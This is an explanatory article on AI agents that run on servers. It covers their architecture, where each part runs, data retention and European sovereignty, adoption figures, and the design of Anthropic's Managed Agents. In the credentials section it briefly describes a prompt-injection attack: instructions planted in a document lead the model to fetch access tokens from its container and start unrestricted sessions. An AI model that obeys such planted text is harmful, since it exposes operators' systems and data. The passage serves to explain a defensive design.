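# AI agents that run on servers: why they are moving there, who can watch them, and what it means for data and sovereignty in Europe

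## What does it mean for an AI agent to run on a server?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, has a tool carry it out, reads the result and then chooses the next action. It can search a folder of contracts or repair a faulty program, and may take hundreds of steps before it reports back, whereas a chatbot answers one question and waits for the next. Some agents run on a person's own computer. Others run on servers, which may belong to the company that makes the model, a cloud company or the organisation that uses the agent. In Europe the choice is also political, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell some of the best-known models and agent services, are American.

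"Running on a server" is a loose description, however. An agent has several parts, and each of them can run on a different machine.

### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, a computation engineers call inference. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. When Anthropic opened its model Claude to developers in 2023, it sold access only to inference, and customers who wanted an agent had to build the rest, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). Apart from the model, the core of an agent is the agent loop, or harness. This is ordinary software that calls the model, passes on its tool requests for execution and returns the results to it.

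A tool is anything the loop can operate for the model, such as a command line, a web search or a database query. Agents reach many tools through MCP servers, which offer functions or data over a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. The agent runs code and edits files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from a mistake. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, give access to the systems that the tools need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the session log as "the append-only log of everything that happened". The software adds entries to this log and never rewrites them.

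In actual products, these boundaries are less clear. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a sandbox, but *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that it covers only the built-in command line, and that tools from MCP servers must provide their own safeguards. Other agents are even less isolated. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines programs such as OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines. These agents run with all the privileges of the person who starts them, and they have no internal barrier to contain a fault in one component.

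### One turn of the loop

The following example is invented. A health insurer in Germany sets up an agent to prepare decisions on claims. Policyholders and clinics send their claims as scanned documents. The agent can read these documents, query an internal database of policies and draft a decision letter, but it cannot send the letter. A claims handler at the insurer checks every draft first.

The handler starts the agent on one claim. The loop first sends the model the insurer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the handler's task. The model returns a tool request to open the claim file. The loop opens it in the sandbox, gets back a diagnosis and a physiotherapy bill for €1,240, appends this text to everything it sent before, and calls the model again. The model then outputs a database query, which the loop runs with the insurer's credentials. The result shows that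 the policy covers 80 percent of such bills. After the third call, the loop saves a draft letter that grants €992. The fourth call produces a short note to the handler and no further tool request, so the loop stops.

Codex works in the same way, and Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the closing message one turn. Because Codex sends the full history with every request, the requests get longer as the work goes on. In the insurer's case, such an agent would send the diagnosis to the model three times, in the second, third and fourth calls. If every step adds a similar amount of text, *n* calls send *n*(*n*+1)/2 times that amount in total, or 55 times for ten calls and 5,050 times for a hundred. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation on the model's servers. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces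 it with a condensed version.

The model therefore receives the handler's question and whatever the agent has read while working on it. This matters a good deal when the model and the loop run in different places.

### Which parts run where

In most agents that people call local, the loop and the tools run on the user's computer, while the model runs in a data centre. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is typical. Anthropic states in *Data usage* that the program runs locally but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. Tool results become part of the next prompt, so the program also sends the contents of any file it opens. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the name of the site to Anthropic for a safety check, even if the customer gets the model from another company, unless the user has turned the check off.

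Users cannot reliably tell from the screen where an agent is running. Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a person steer the agent from elsewhere while it runs on their own machine. Claude Code on the web may look much the same, but it works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. OpenAI offers Codex as a program for the user's computer, Codex CLI, and as a cloud service, and both use the same agent loop.

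Asking who runs each part is more useful. The table lists five placements. The agent is local in the first two, because its loop and tools run on the user's own computer. It is hosted in the other three, because its loop runs on a server, regardless of who owns that server.

| Placement | Model | Agent loop | Sandbox | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the device | User's device, usually with an open-weight model | User's device | User's device | AgenTEE, a research prototype |
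| Local loop, remote model | Provider | User's device | User's device | Codex CLI; Claude Code in its local form |
| Self-hosted sandbox | Provider | Provider | Operator | Claude Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes |
| Everything at the provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Claude Managed Agents in its standard form |
| Everything on the operator's servers | Operator, usually with an open-weight model (variant: provider) | Operator | Operator | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, for the variant |

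An open-weight model has weights, the numbers produced by training, that its developer has published so that others can download and run it. Using such a model is the usual way to keep everything on one device, though perhaps not the only one. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the loop, the model and outside applications in separate protected virtual machines on a small computer board. With this design, a company could deliver secret weights to a customer's device without letting the device's operating system read them. The protection slowed the agent by less than 5.15 percent, but this figure is approximate because the chips the design needs were not yet on sale and the researchers used a substitute. The researchers also note that most current agents rely on cloud services.

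Switching from a remote model to one on the device can take little more than a change of settings. Codex CLI sends its model requests to an address the user can set, so InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes its agent loop as independent of any one model. If the address belongs to a model server on the same machine, no data has to leave the machine for inference, but the user is limited to models that fit on it.

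With a self-hosted sandbox, the agent's loop and its tools run in different places. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes this setup for Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service. The customer runs a small program, the worker, inside its own network. The worker collects tool requests from a queue at Anthropic, carries them out locally and sends back the results. Our invented insurer could therefore keep its database closed to outside connections. The answer to each query would still go to Anthropic, because the model needs it to choose the next step, so only the data that the agent never reads would stay inside the insurer's network.

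If the provider hosts everything, the sandbox also runs on the provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, each session in its standard service gets a fresh Linux container, and the customer can limit which outside addresses the container may contact. Google offers a similar service that uses narrow access tokens instead of general credentials inside the sandbox, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. The insurer would then need a controlled path from the provider's servers to its own database. Anthropic has a limited preview of such a path, which is a tunnel to MCP servers inside a customer's network.

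Advertising for the last placement can suggest more than it delivers. On 12 November 2026 Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers run Managed Agents themselves. "Every part of the service" then runs in the customer's own cloud or data centre, according to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). The service here includes the loop, the sandboxes, the credentials and the session log, but not the model. Claude still runs outside the customer's network, as Pogorelec notes in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). File contents, command output and fetched pages therefore all go to whoever supplies the model, according to Vonk's *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (2026). To keep the diagnosis in the insurer's claim on its own machines throughout, the insurer would have to run a model there too, which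 it cannot do with Claude.

An agent's session log can be stored in a different place from its model, loop and sandbox. *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a public beta from Anthropic that lets companies run Claude Code sessions inside their own networks. A customer can configure such a session to get its inference from Amazon or Google, but the content of the session still goes to Anthropic.

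### Provider, operator and user

A hosted agent involves a provider, an operator and a user. The provider supplies the model, the hosting service or both. The operator is the organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for what it does; EU law calls it the deployer. The user is the person who gives the agent its tasks. In the example, the insurer is the operator and the claims handler is the user. The policyholder is neither, although the agent reads their diagnosis and drafts a decision about their money. A programmer who runs Codex on a private laptop is both operator and user.

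"Provider" often refers to more than one company. Abdollahi and colleagues distinguish between the firm that trains the model, the firm that writes the agent, and the firms whose applications the agent calls, and they assume that none of these trusts the others. A customer can also sign a contract with one company and have its requests processed on another's machines. As of May 2026, requests from customers who bought Claude through Microsoft's Foundry platform went to Anthropic's infrastructure.

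Each change in where part of an agent runs shifts duties between the provider and the customer. For self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic's *Security model* makes the provider responsible for the integrity of sessions and the work queue, and for keeping customers separate from one another. The customer is responsible for the rest: the software in the sandbox, the firewall rules, storing keys and deleting whatever passes through its worker. Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox and cannot know when a key has leaked. An insurer that brings the sandbox in-house to gain control therefore also takes on work the provider used to do, and needs staff who can do it.

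### Residency, retention and sovereignty

Deciding where an agent should run raises three separate questions: where a company processes and stores the data, how long it keeps the data, and who owns the company and its systems and whose law applies to them. Discussions tend to merge these questions, but the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others.

Data residency is a commitment about the region in which data is stored, processed or both. For example, some business customers of Claude Science, Anthropic's product for scientific work, can choose "US-only inference". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, this setting keeps the model's computation in the United States. A commitment about where inference runs does not by itself determine where session logs are stored.

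Retention can differ between products of the same company, regardless of region. In May 2026, Anthropic's standard retention period for Claude Code was 30 days for business customers and five years for consumers who let the company train models on their data. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider commits not to store prompts and outputs after answering a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows that eligibility depends on the feature and that certain models require 30 days of storage.

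The design of the loop also affects what the provider stores. Codex resends the whole history with each request, partly so that OpenAI need not store it, which makes zero data retention possible. Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents keeps the history on its servers so that a long task can pause and resume. For that reason, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service did not qualify for zero data retention as of 5 December 2026, except in the version that customers host themselves. But Vonk notes that the self-hosted server has no age limit after which it deletes sessions, so an insurer that sets no deletion rule would keep every diagnosis on its own premises indefinitely.

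Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to control its data and systems, and keep them running, without depending on a foreign company or government. Neither a nearby data centre nor a short retention period guarantees it. According to KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), customers who use the self-hosted version of Managed Agents can choose who supplies the model. Vonk lists the options as Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, if necessary behind the customer's own gateway. All four companies are American, and the model is Claude in every case.

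Vonk, who has read the documentation but not run the service, gives a small example of such dependence. If a customer gets Claude directly from Anthropic and a safety filter declines a request, another Claude model, possibly a weaker one, may answer instead. Anthropic picks the substitute, and the customer finds out only by reading the session log. Customers who know about this feature can switch it off. Vonk advises public bodies to record in their data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that EU law requires for high-risk processing of personal data, that they manage the agent themselves but still depend on one vendor for the model.

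## Why are agents moving to servers, and how far has the move gone?

The current wave of hosted agents began with programming. On 16 May 2025 OpenAI released a cloud version of Codex as a research preview, an early version for paying customers to try. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says that each task ran in its own sandbox with a copy of the customer's code and typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. The local version, Codex CLI, was only a month old. Anthropic followed on 20 October 2025 with a preview of Claude Code on the web. Willison's *Claude Code for web* (2025) described it as Anthropic's answer to the cloud version of Codex and to Jules, Google's coding agent. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025) said the product was especially good for questions about a code base, routine bug fixes and changes the agent could check with automated tests. Anthropic made it generally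 available, as a finished product open to regular customers, on 23 September 2026.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, relaunched its cloud agents in February 2026. Each agent has a virtual machine where it can run the software it is writing, click through it and record a video of the result (Nelle and Robbins, *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*).

Cloud companies meanwhile built services for customers who develop their own agents. Microsoft opened Azure AI Foundry Agent Service to all customers three days after the Codex launch (MadsBolaris, 2025, *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Foundry Agent Service*). Amazon opened Bedrock AgentCore to all customers on 13 October 2025 and allowed runs of up to eight hours (AWS, 2025, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). Customers could run any agent loop on AgentCore.

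In 2026 several providers began to supply the loop too. Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents as a public beta on 8 April. Google added managed agents to its Gemini API on 19 May (Çevik and Schmid, *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API*, 2026), and Amazon's ready-made loop became generally available on 17 June. Microsoft let customers choose the loop when it previewed its new hosted agents on 22 April. By August both the hosted agents and Microsoft's own loop were generally available, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Agent Framework Harness and Hosted Agents Reach General Availability* (2026).

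Also on 22 April, OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which do office work and run in the cloud. A team can build one together and use it from ChatGPT or from Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives examples such as an agent that reviews employees' software requests and one that researches suppliers. Workspace agents have since become generally available to business and education customers.

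### Which reasons for moving require a server?

An agent on a laptop stops when the laptop goes to sleep. This mattered little for the Codex tasks of 2025, which rarely took more than half an hour, but it matters more now that runs at Cursor can last days or even weeks (Ma, *What we’ve learned building cloud agents*). In August 2026, Amazon added sessions that can last up to 14 days (Tarre, 2026, *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*).

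But a long task only needs a machine that stays on, and that machine could be in the user's own home. Lloyd's *Get agents off your machine* rejects this option in one sentence ("A Mac Mini in your closet isn't going to cut it") without explaining why. Lloyd's company, Warp, sells a cloud product for agents.

Servers also fail. Ma recalls that the first test version of Cursor's cloud agents often operated at "one 9 of reliability", meaning that it worked about 90 percent of the time. Cursor had moved a design that worked on laptops to servers, where machines drop out and model services have outages. Reliability passed 99 percent after the company rebuilt the agent loop on Temporal, software that keeps track of a long job so that another machine can resume it. A cloud agent that stops to ask for permission may also wait hours before the user notices, so Cursor instructs its cloud agents to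 act more independently than its local ones.

Running many agents at once is a good reason for programmers to move them to servers, but a weaker one for most other people. Nelle and Robbins point out that local agents compete with one another, and with their user, for the computer's resources. Lloyd reports that a top-model MacBook already strains when it runs two builds of Warp's source code into a working application at the same time. In both cases the load comes from building and testing software, since the model usually runs elsewhere. An agent that reads insurance claims and queries a database puts far less strain on a laptop.

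Even among programmers, heavy users are much more likely to run agents in parallel. Cursor groups its customers by how much text its models process for them. In the most active group, 86.6 percent started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2 percent of customers between the median and the top tenth.

A better reason to use a server is that some agents run on a schedule, respond to events or serve several people. An agent that compiles figures every Friday, or answers colleagues' questions as they come in, needs a machine that is on at the right time and that no employee takes home. OpenAI's accounting team uses a workspace agent to prepare parts of its month-end accounts. An early tester at the software company Rippling says another automated sales research that had taken each representative five to six hours a week. Both examples come from OpenAI's announcement,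 which does not explain how the savings were measured. Clinics send claims to the invented German insurer at all hours, and several handlers work on them, so an agent tied to one handler's laptop would be a poor fit. A server in the insurer's own building would work as well as a provider's.

Central control of credentials is harder to judge. A local agent usually acts with the logins of whoever started it. Microsoft gives every hosted agent its own identity, so a company can decide what the agent may open and trace its actions afterwards. OpenAI lets administrators suspend an agent or limit which tools it can use. These are advantages for an organisation with hundreds of agents. However, much of the argument in Microsoft's *Introducing the new hosted agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) concerns a danger that does not arise when employees run agents on their own laptops. If two customers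 use an agent on the same shared server, one customer's files and credentials may be exposed to the other, so Microsoft gives each session a separate virtual machine.

Anthropic and Amazon also stress the work of building an agent loop and keeping it up to date. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* says that developers previously spent time "reworking your agent loops for every model upgrade". AWS's *AgentCore harness is now generally available* (2026) says that most teams spend their time building a durable loop, but gives no figures. Ma gives a more concrete example from Cursor, whose early loop checked the agent's work after every task and forced it to save its changes. As the models improved, Cursor removed such rules and left more of the decisions to the agent. A customer that had built its own loop would have had to notice that the rules were no longer needed and remove them itself.

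Yet a provider can maintain a loop without hosting it. OpenAI and Anthropic also update Codex CLI and Claude Code, which people run on their laptops. Avoiding maintenance is therefore a reason to use somebody else's loop, whether it runs on a laptop or a server. Anthropic advertises that in its internal tests on generating structured files, Managed Agents succeeded up to 10 percentage points more often than a standard prompting loop. Those tests compared a better loop with a simpler one and did not measure the effect of running either on a server.

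Moving an agent to a server also creates work. On a laptop, an agent can use the programs, settings and test data its user has already installed. In the cloud, someone has to recreate them, and Ma writes that mistakes are hard to spot because a missing component often makes results slightly worse without triggering an error message. Cursor's staff sometimes blamed the model for such problems at first. Lloyd is more optimistic and expects agents to take over much of the tedious set-up, which Cursor is also working towards.

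### What providers gain from hosting

Nearly everyone who argues for hosting agents also sells that hosting. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour a hosted session is active, on top of the normal price for the model. A session that was active continuously for 30 days would cost $57.60 in hosting fees. The model charges for a long-running agent are likely to be much higher, so the fee alone is probably not Anthropic's main reason for offering hosting.

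A bigger gain for providers is that customers find it harder to leave. In *Google's Managed Agents Put Your Runtime in Google's Cloud*, Schmalbach acknowledges that Google's service can save developers a lot of infrastructure work, but warns that it also moves more of their product into Google's cloud. Depending on the settings, Google may hold the agent's files, network rules and stored interactions. A company that only buys inference can switch models by changing its own software, but one that also relies on the provider to run the agent loop and store its history has more to move.

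Providers try to make customers depend on either their models or their computers. Anthropic built Managed Agents specifically for its own model, Claude. Amazon and Microsoft offer models from several companies because they earn money from the computers the agents run on. Microsoft advertises its service with the words "No lock-in". Amazon lets customers switch models mid-session and export the loop as code, although the exported code is meant to run on the same Amazon platform. Along with the practical reasons for hosting, the wish to keep customers helps to explain why so many companies announced similar services within a few months.

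### How much work has actually moved?

Cursor provides the most direct measurements, reporting what share of its own merged pull requests come from cloud agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it into the main version. Nelle and Robbins put the share at more than 30 percent in February 2026. InfoQ (2026) gave 35 percent in April, and Ma reported more than 40 percent around May. *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud*, a Daily News digest, gives 56 percent, up from 10 percent in December, but it is a second-hand summary and deserves less trust.

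The trend is steep, but Cursor is unusual because its engineers build the product they are using and have a strong reason to use it a lot. A count of pull requests also treats a one-line correction the same as a new feature.

In June 2026, according to Cursor's data on its customers, about a third of the conversations in which a person gave a cloud agent a single instruction led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more exchanges. Developers merged 67 percent of the pull requests from the single-instruction conversations and 59 percent of those from the longer ones. Multiplying these figures gives a rough success rate of 22 percent for single instructions and almost 50 percent for the longer conversations. Some short conversations were probably questions that were not meant to change code. Still, the developers who got the most out of cloud agents stayed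 involved after assigning a task.

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) provides figures from outside the companies. It uses marks that agents leave on their work to count their pull requests on the public part of GitHub, the website where many programmers store their code. The table shows the counts for the week of 26 October 2026. Some commentary in the same edition still uses older numbers, such as its description of Codex as flat at around 150,000 pull requests a week.

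| Agent | Marked pull requests in the week | Change over four weeks | Where the counted agents ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.6 million | −2% | Local and hosted, not separated |
| Codex | 318,000 (estimate) | +12% | Hosted |
| Cursor | 119,000 | +20% | Hosted |
| Jules | 23,134 | −10% | Hosted |
| GitHub Copilot agent | 12,025 | −24% | Hosted |
| Devin | 10,623 | −45% | Hosted |

The five agents below Claude Code are hosted, and together they opened about 480,000 public pull requests in that week. That is 23 percent of the table's total, and any hosted runs of Claude Code would add to it. The hosted share of all agent work can't be calculated from these counts, because local runs of Codex leave no public trace, much of the work in Cursor's editor appears under the programmer's own name, and companies keep most of their code private. Hosting does not guarantee growth, since the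 counts for three of the five hosted agents fell over four weeks.

The use of agents can also grow without more of them running on servers. According to InfoQ, 2.5 times as many Cursor customers used automatic text completion as used agents in March 2025, and a year later twice as many used agents as used completion. These figures include agents that run locally.

Outside programming, the evidence is much thinner and comes mainly from vendors and their customers. Anthropic's launch page features several satisfied companies, including the online retailer Rakuten, which deployed each of its specialist agents within a week. Such statements show that some organisations use hosted agents for sales, finance and marketing, but not how many do or how many tried one and gave up. Plushcap's *Cloud agents* counts how often technology companies mention the subject on their blogs, and found 54 mentions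 in 2025 and 738 in 2026 up to mid-November. These counts measure marketing, and could rise just as much if few people used the products.

### What keeps agents on the user's own machine

OpenClaw, an open-source local agent that takes instructions through messaging apps, became popular in early 2026, while the large providers were promoting the cloud. It can handle email, calendars and files, and it usually calls a remote model. Some owners leave it running all the time on a spare computer, so it can work on a schedule without a provider hosting its loop. Nobody has a central count of the agents running on private machines, so it is hard to estimate what share of agent work OpenClaw does from its popularity.

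Haldar's *The tension between local and cloud agents* gives the fullest argument for keeping agents local. It compares using a cloud agent to living in a new hotel room, and using a local agent to living at home, where everything is messy but within reach. A local agent can look through the downloads folder, find changes in another project that the user has not yet uploaded, and work in a browser that is already logged in everywhere. It can also build on its earlier work. Haldar's agent writes daily news briefs and checks the folder of old ones to avoid repetition. Haldar argues that reproducing this in the cloud would be expensive and "a privacy nightmare", because the user would have to move practically the whole computer there.

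Haldar acknowledges that the argument depends on the type of work. If an agent stays inside one code project, where it runs would make little difference. Haldar also considers the cloud "definitely the right environment for enterprise agents", partly because such agents start from a clean state. Haldar therefore disagrees with Lloyd less than the titles of their articles suggest. Lloyd writes about companies with many agents, while Haldar writes about one person with a familiar computer.

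Remote control has weakened one of the arguments for running agents in the cloud. Google Labs' *AgentBridge* lists starting and checking tasks from a phone among the advantages of hosted agents. Claude Code's Remote Control and a similar feature from OpenAI now offer the same for local agents, though the user's computer still has to stay awake. Haldar says these features have made the case for local agents even stronger.

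Some developers are trying to give cloud agents the context they lack. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can upload a project that is not on GitHub to a cloud session, including the history of all its branches. This gives the agent the code, but not the user's downloads folder or logged-in browser. AgentBridge, an experiment by Google Labs, uses a second agent to read local files. As with a self-hosted sandbox, a small program on the user's computer collects requests from a queue, but here the second agent reads the files and returns an answer, so the cloud agent never has to see them. In the version Google Labs built, the second agent calls Google's Gemini model over the internet, so the files' contents can still leave the computer. Google Labs suggests a model that runs offline as an alternative.

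Running the model on the device as well would solve this problem, but it is demanding. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a MacBook Pro with an M1 Max chip and 64 gigabytes of memory, using compressed open-weight models from the Qwen3 family. The programming agent solved 94 of 500 real software problems (18.8 percent) from a standard test called SWE-Bench Verified. On average, a successful attempt took 4.6 minutes and used 1.5 watt-hours, while a failed one took 9 minutes and used 3.0 watt-hours, about 3 percent of a large laptop battery. In one example, the graphics processor repeatedly drew more than 40 watts and reached almost 95 °C.

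Most of the agent's 500 attempts failed, and these failures used 90 percent of the total of about 1,358 watt-hours. The agent therefore used 14.4 watt-hours for every problem it solved, or about a seventh of a 100-watt-hour battery, compared with three percent per attempt. Looking up answers on the web used much less energy. On a set of questions that require several documents, the larger of two models answered 62 percent correctly and used 0.35 watt-hours per failure. The other, much smaller model used 0.10 watt-hours per failure but answered only 21 percent correctly.

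Pham and colleagues then built AgentStop, a small program that stops an agent early if its attempt seems likely to fail. It estimates the chance of success from how confident the model was in the words it produced, how much it wrote at each step and whether it kept repeating itself. This cut the wasted energy by 15 to 20 percent and lost fewer than 5 percent of the successful attempts. The predictions were only moderately accurate, and for the smallest model they were no better than guessing.

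Claude Code and Codex CLI normally don't put this load on the battery, because their models run elsewhere. The results also come from a single type of laptop and from models that newer ones have surpassed. Pham and colleagues cite research in which local models' performance per watt on simpler tasks grew two- to threefold each year, but they still see a large gap between local and cloud efficiency. Hardware companies have an interest in closing that gap. IDC (2026), a market research firm that advises them, argues that devices will matter more once AI acts on a person's behalf, because devices hold the context and verify identity. But IDC concedes that the first generation of computers with special AI chips moved little inference off the cloud.

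### Which work runs where

Well-defined programming tasks have moved to servers the furthest. An agent can fix a bug or write tests in a copy of the code, run the code to check the result, and submit the change for approval. It needs little from the programmer's computer to do this. Programming is the only kind of work for which there are substantial counts. Recurring team tasks, such as writing weekly reports or sorting customer requests, suit a server at least as well, but it is unknown how many organisations have moved them.

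There are still good reasons to run agents locally for personal work across many files and accounts, and for programming in which a person corrects the agent every few moments. When OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex, it admitted that delegating a task took longer than editing interactively. Agents that run entirely on the device remain a small category and mainly interest people who value privacy more than speed and quality.

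A growing part of programming combines local and cloud agents. Cursor's latest editor shows both in the same sidebar. A Claude Code user can plan a change on a laptop, send it to the cloud for the long part of the work, then bring the session back. OpenAI predicted in 2025 that the two ways of working would merge, and for programmers this is already happening.

The insurer's claims agent does a recurring team task, so it should run on a server. Whether a provider should own that server is a separate decision, and buyers don't always have a choice. In November 2026, Amplifying had details of the business versions of 15 coding agents, and only five of them could run on a customer's own servers or in the customer's private section of a cloud.

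## How does a hosted agent work, step by step?

A server can fail while the insurer's agent is halfway through a claim, and the agent needs access to a database that outsiders must not reach. How well a hosted agent handles both problems depends on how its provider connects the parts. Managed Agents is a useful example because Anthropic described both its current design, on 8 April 2026, and an earlier version that its engineers had abandoned.

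### The first version: everything in one container

The first version of Managed Agents put the agent loop, the sandbox and the session log in a single container, a package of software that runs apart from the other programs on the same machine. This let the agent edit files directly, and Anthropic's engineers did not have to design connections between separate services.

But when a container failed, the session log was lost with it. If the insurer's agent had already read 40 pages of a hospital file, the handler would have had to start again from page one.

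Containers that froze were also hard to repair. Engineers could follow a session only through a stream of events, which looked the same whether the loop had a bug, the network had dropped a message or the container had gone offline. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container. Many containers also held customers' data, so in practice, Anthropic writes, "we lacked the ability to debug". In the insurer's case, opening a command line would have given the engineer access to diagnoses stored on the disk.

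The container also held credentials, including access tokens, alongside code the model had just written. An attacker could plant instructions in a document the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, to make the model retrieve those tokens. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Tokens with narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but Anthropic did not want to rely on them. It would have had to guess what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable.

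Anthropic had also designed the loop on the assumption that everything it worked on was in the same container as the loop. Customers who wanted the agent to use systems in their private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's loop themselves.

### Separating the loop, the sandbox and the log

Anthropic's engineers then moved the loop out of the container and stored the session log separately from both. They call the model and its loop the "brain", and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". The parts now communicate through a few simple calls.

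| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool and returns the result as text |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches the log of a session |
| `getEvents()` | Fetches a chosen part of the log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new loop for an existing session |

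The loop sends `execute` the name of a tool and some input, and gets text back. The call is the same whether the tool runs in a container, on a phone or, to use Anthropic's example, in a Pokémon emulator. Similarly, an operating system lets a program use the same command to read from a 1970s disk or a modern drive.

The separation also makes it easier to replace the loop when a new model arrives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so Anthropic's loop cleared part of that text and let the model start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became useless. Anthropic can now remove such a feature without changing the sandbox or the log.

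### One claim, two crashes

Suppose the insurer processes the €1,240 physiotherapy claim on Anthropic's standard hosted service. It has already defined an agent (a model, instructions and tools) and an environment (the sandbox's software and network rules). It can reuse both for every claim, but each claim gets its own session and sandbox.

The handler's message becomes the first event in the session log. A loop reads the log and calls the model, which can start before any sandbox exists. The model returns a request to read the scanned claim. The loop uses `provision` to set up a sandbox containing the scan, and `execute` to run the tool that reads it. The result contains the diagnosis and the bill, and the loop adds it to the log with `emitEvent`. The model then requests the database query, which goes to an MCP server outside the sandbox. The log then also contains the policy's coverage,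 80 percent.

If the sandbox crashes while the agent is writing the letter, the loop keeps running because it runs elsewhere. It treats the crash as a failed tool request and reports the error to the model. If the model tries again, the loop sets up a new sandbox from the same recipe. The diagnosis, the bill and the coverage rate are still in the log. If the half-written letter existed only on the crashed sandbox's disk, it is probably gone and the agent has to write it again. Anthropic saves a container's state when a session goes idle, but that helps more with an overnight pause than with a crash in the middle of a task.

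A little later, the loop crashes as well. The service starts a new one with `wake`. The new loop fetches the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event. It needs nothing from the old loop's memory, and the handler may notice only a short delay.

A loop crash is harder to handle if it happens after the sandbox has saved the letter but before the loop has recorded the result. The log then ends with a request and no result, and the log alone doesn't show the new loop whether the letter exists. Repeating the request would only overwrite a draft, but repeating a bank transfer might pay the policyholder twice. Anthropic's description does not cover this case. Programmers commonly give each payment a unique number so that the bank's system can reject a duplicate. The insurer should do the same before it lets the agent pay claims.

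Anthropic can therefore replace a sandbox or a loop, but not the session log, so it makes the log durable and lets the other parts fail. Once the letter is finished, the model returns its note to the handler and the session goes idle. If the policyholder complains a week later, the handler can reopen the session and ask why the agent applied the 80 percent rate.

### The log as a memory for long tasks

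The session log records every model call, tool call and result, so on a long task it soon becomes too long for the model to process at once. Some loops, such as Codex's, replace older material with a summary, but this may lose details the agent needs later.

Managed Agents keeps the original log as well as the summary. The loop can use `getEvents` to retrieve a section of the log by its position, such as the few events that led up to a decision, and can rearrange the retrieved text before passing it to the model. If a summary of a 300-page hospital file omits the date of the first treatment, the agent can still get the date from the log, but it must first notice that the date is missing, and it may not.

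An Anthropic feature called dreaming also uses these logs. A scheduled process looks for patterns in past sessions and updates notes that agents can use in later ones. The feature was in a limited research preview in late November 2026. It could help the insurer's agent stop repeating a mistake with a certain type of bill, but the insurer would have to keep one policyholder's medical details out of the notes the agent uses for other policyholders.

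### A faster start

In the first version, every session had to start a container, copy any source code and fetch waiting messages before the model could begin, even if the agent never used the container. In the new version, the model can start straight away.

Anthropic measured the effect on time to first token, the wait between the service accepting a task and the model producing its first text. The median wait fell by roughly 60 percent. The 95th percentile, which only one session in 20 exceeds, fell by more than 90 percent.

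Anthropic made these measurements itself and compared its service only with its own earlier design. It reports the reductions but not the actual times, so readers can't tell whether Managed Agents starts faster than a competitor's service. The figures also don't measure how much sooner an agent finishes. The insurer's agent needs a sandbox almost immediately to open the scanned claim. Anthropic says the sandbox starts while the model is already working, which hides some of the delay. The handler would see the first words sooner, but the finished letter might arrive only slightly earlier.

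### How credentials stay out of the sandbox

The agent needs an access token to query the insurer's policy database. In the new design, the insurer stores this token in a vault outside the sandbox. When the model requests a query, the request and a separate token identifying the session go to a proxy, a program that acts as a go-between. The proxy finds the right access token in the vault, contacts the MCP server in front of the database and returns the answer. Neither the loop nor the sandbox ever receives the access token.

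Anthropic encrypts the credentials before storing them. Customers can add a secret to the vault, but the service never shows it again, even to them. Pluto Security, a security company, considers the vault the strongest part of the service's security.

Source code needs a different arrangement, because the agent works on a copy inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's April description, the service uses the repository's access token while setting up the sandbox. It copies the code and connects the copy to the original, so the agent can fetch and submit changes without handling the token. The description leaves unclear whether other programs in the sandbox could read the token, since Git, the program that manages the code, often keeps such tokens in a settings file they could open. In June, Anthropic listed GitHub tokens among the credentials in its vault, which would be a safer place for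 them.

Many command-line programs read a key from the settings of the machine they run on. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a way to run these programs with only a placeholder for the key in the sandbox. The customer specifies which addresses may receive the key. When the program contacts one of them and the sandbox's network rules allow the connection, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key.

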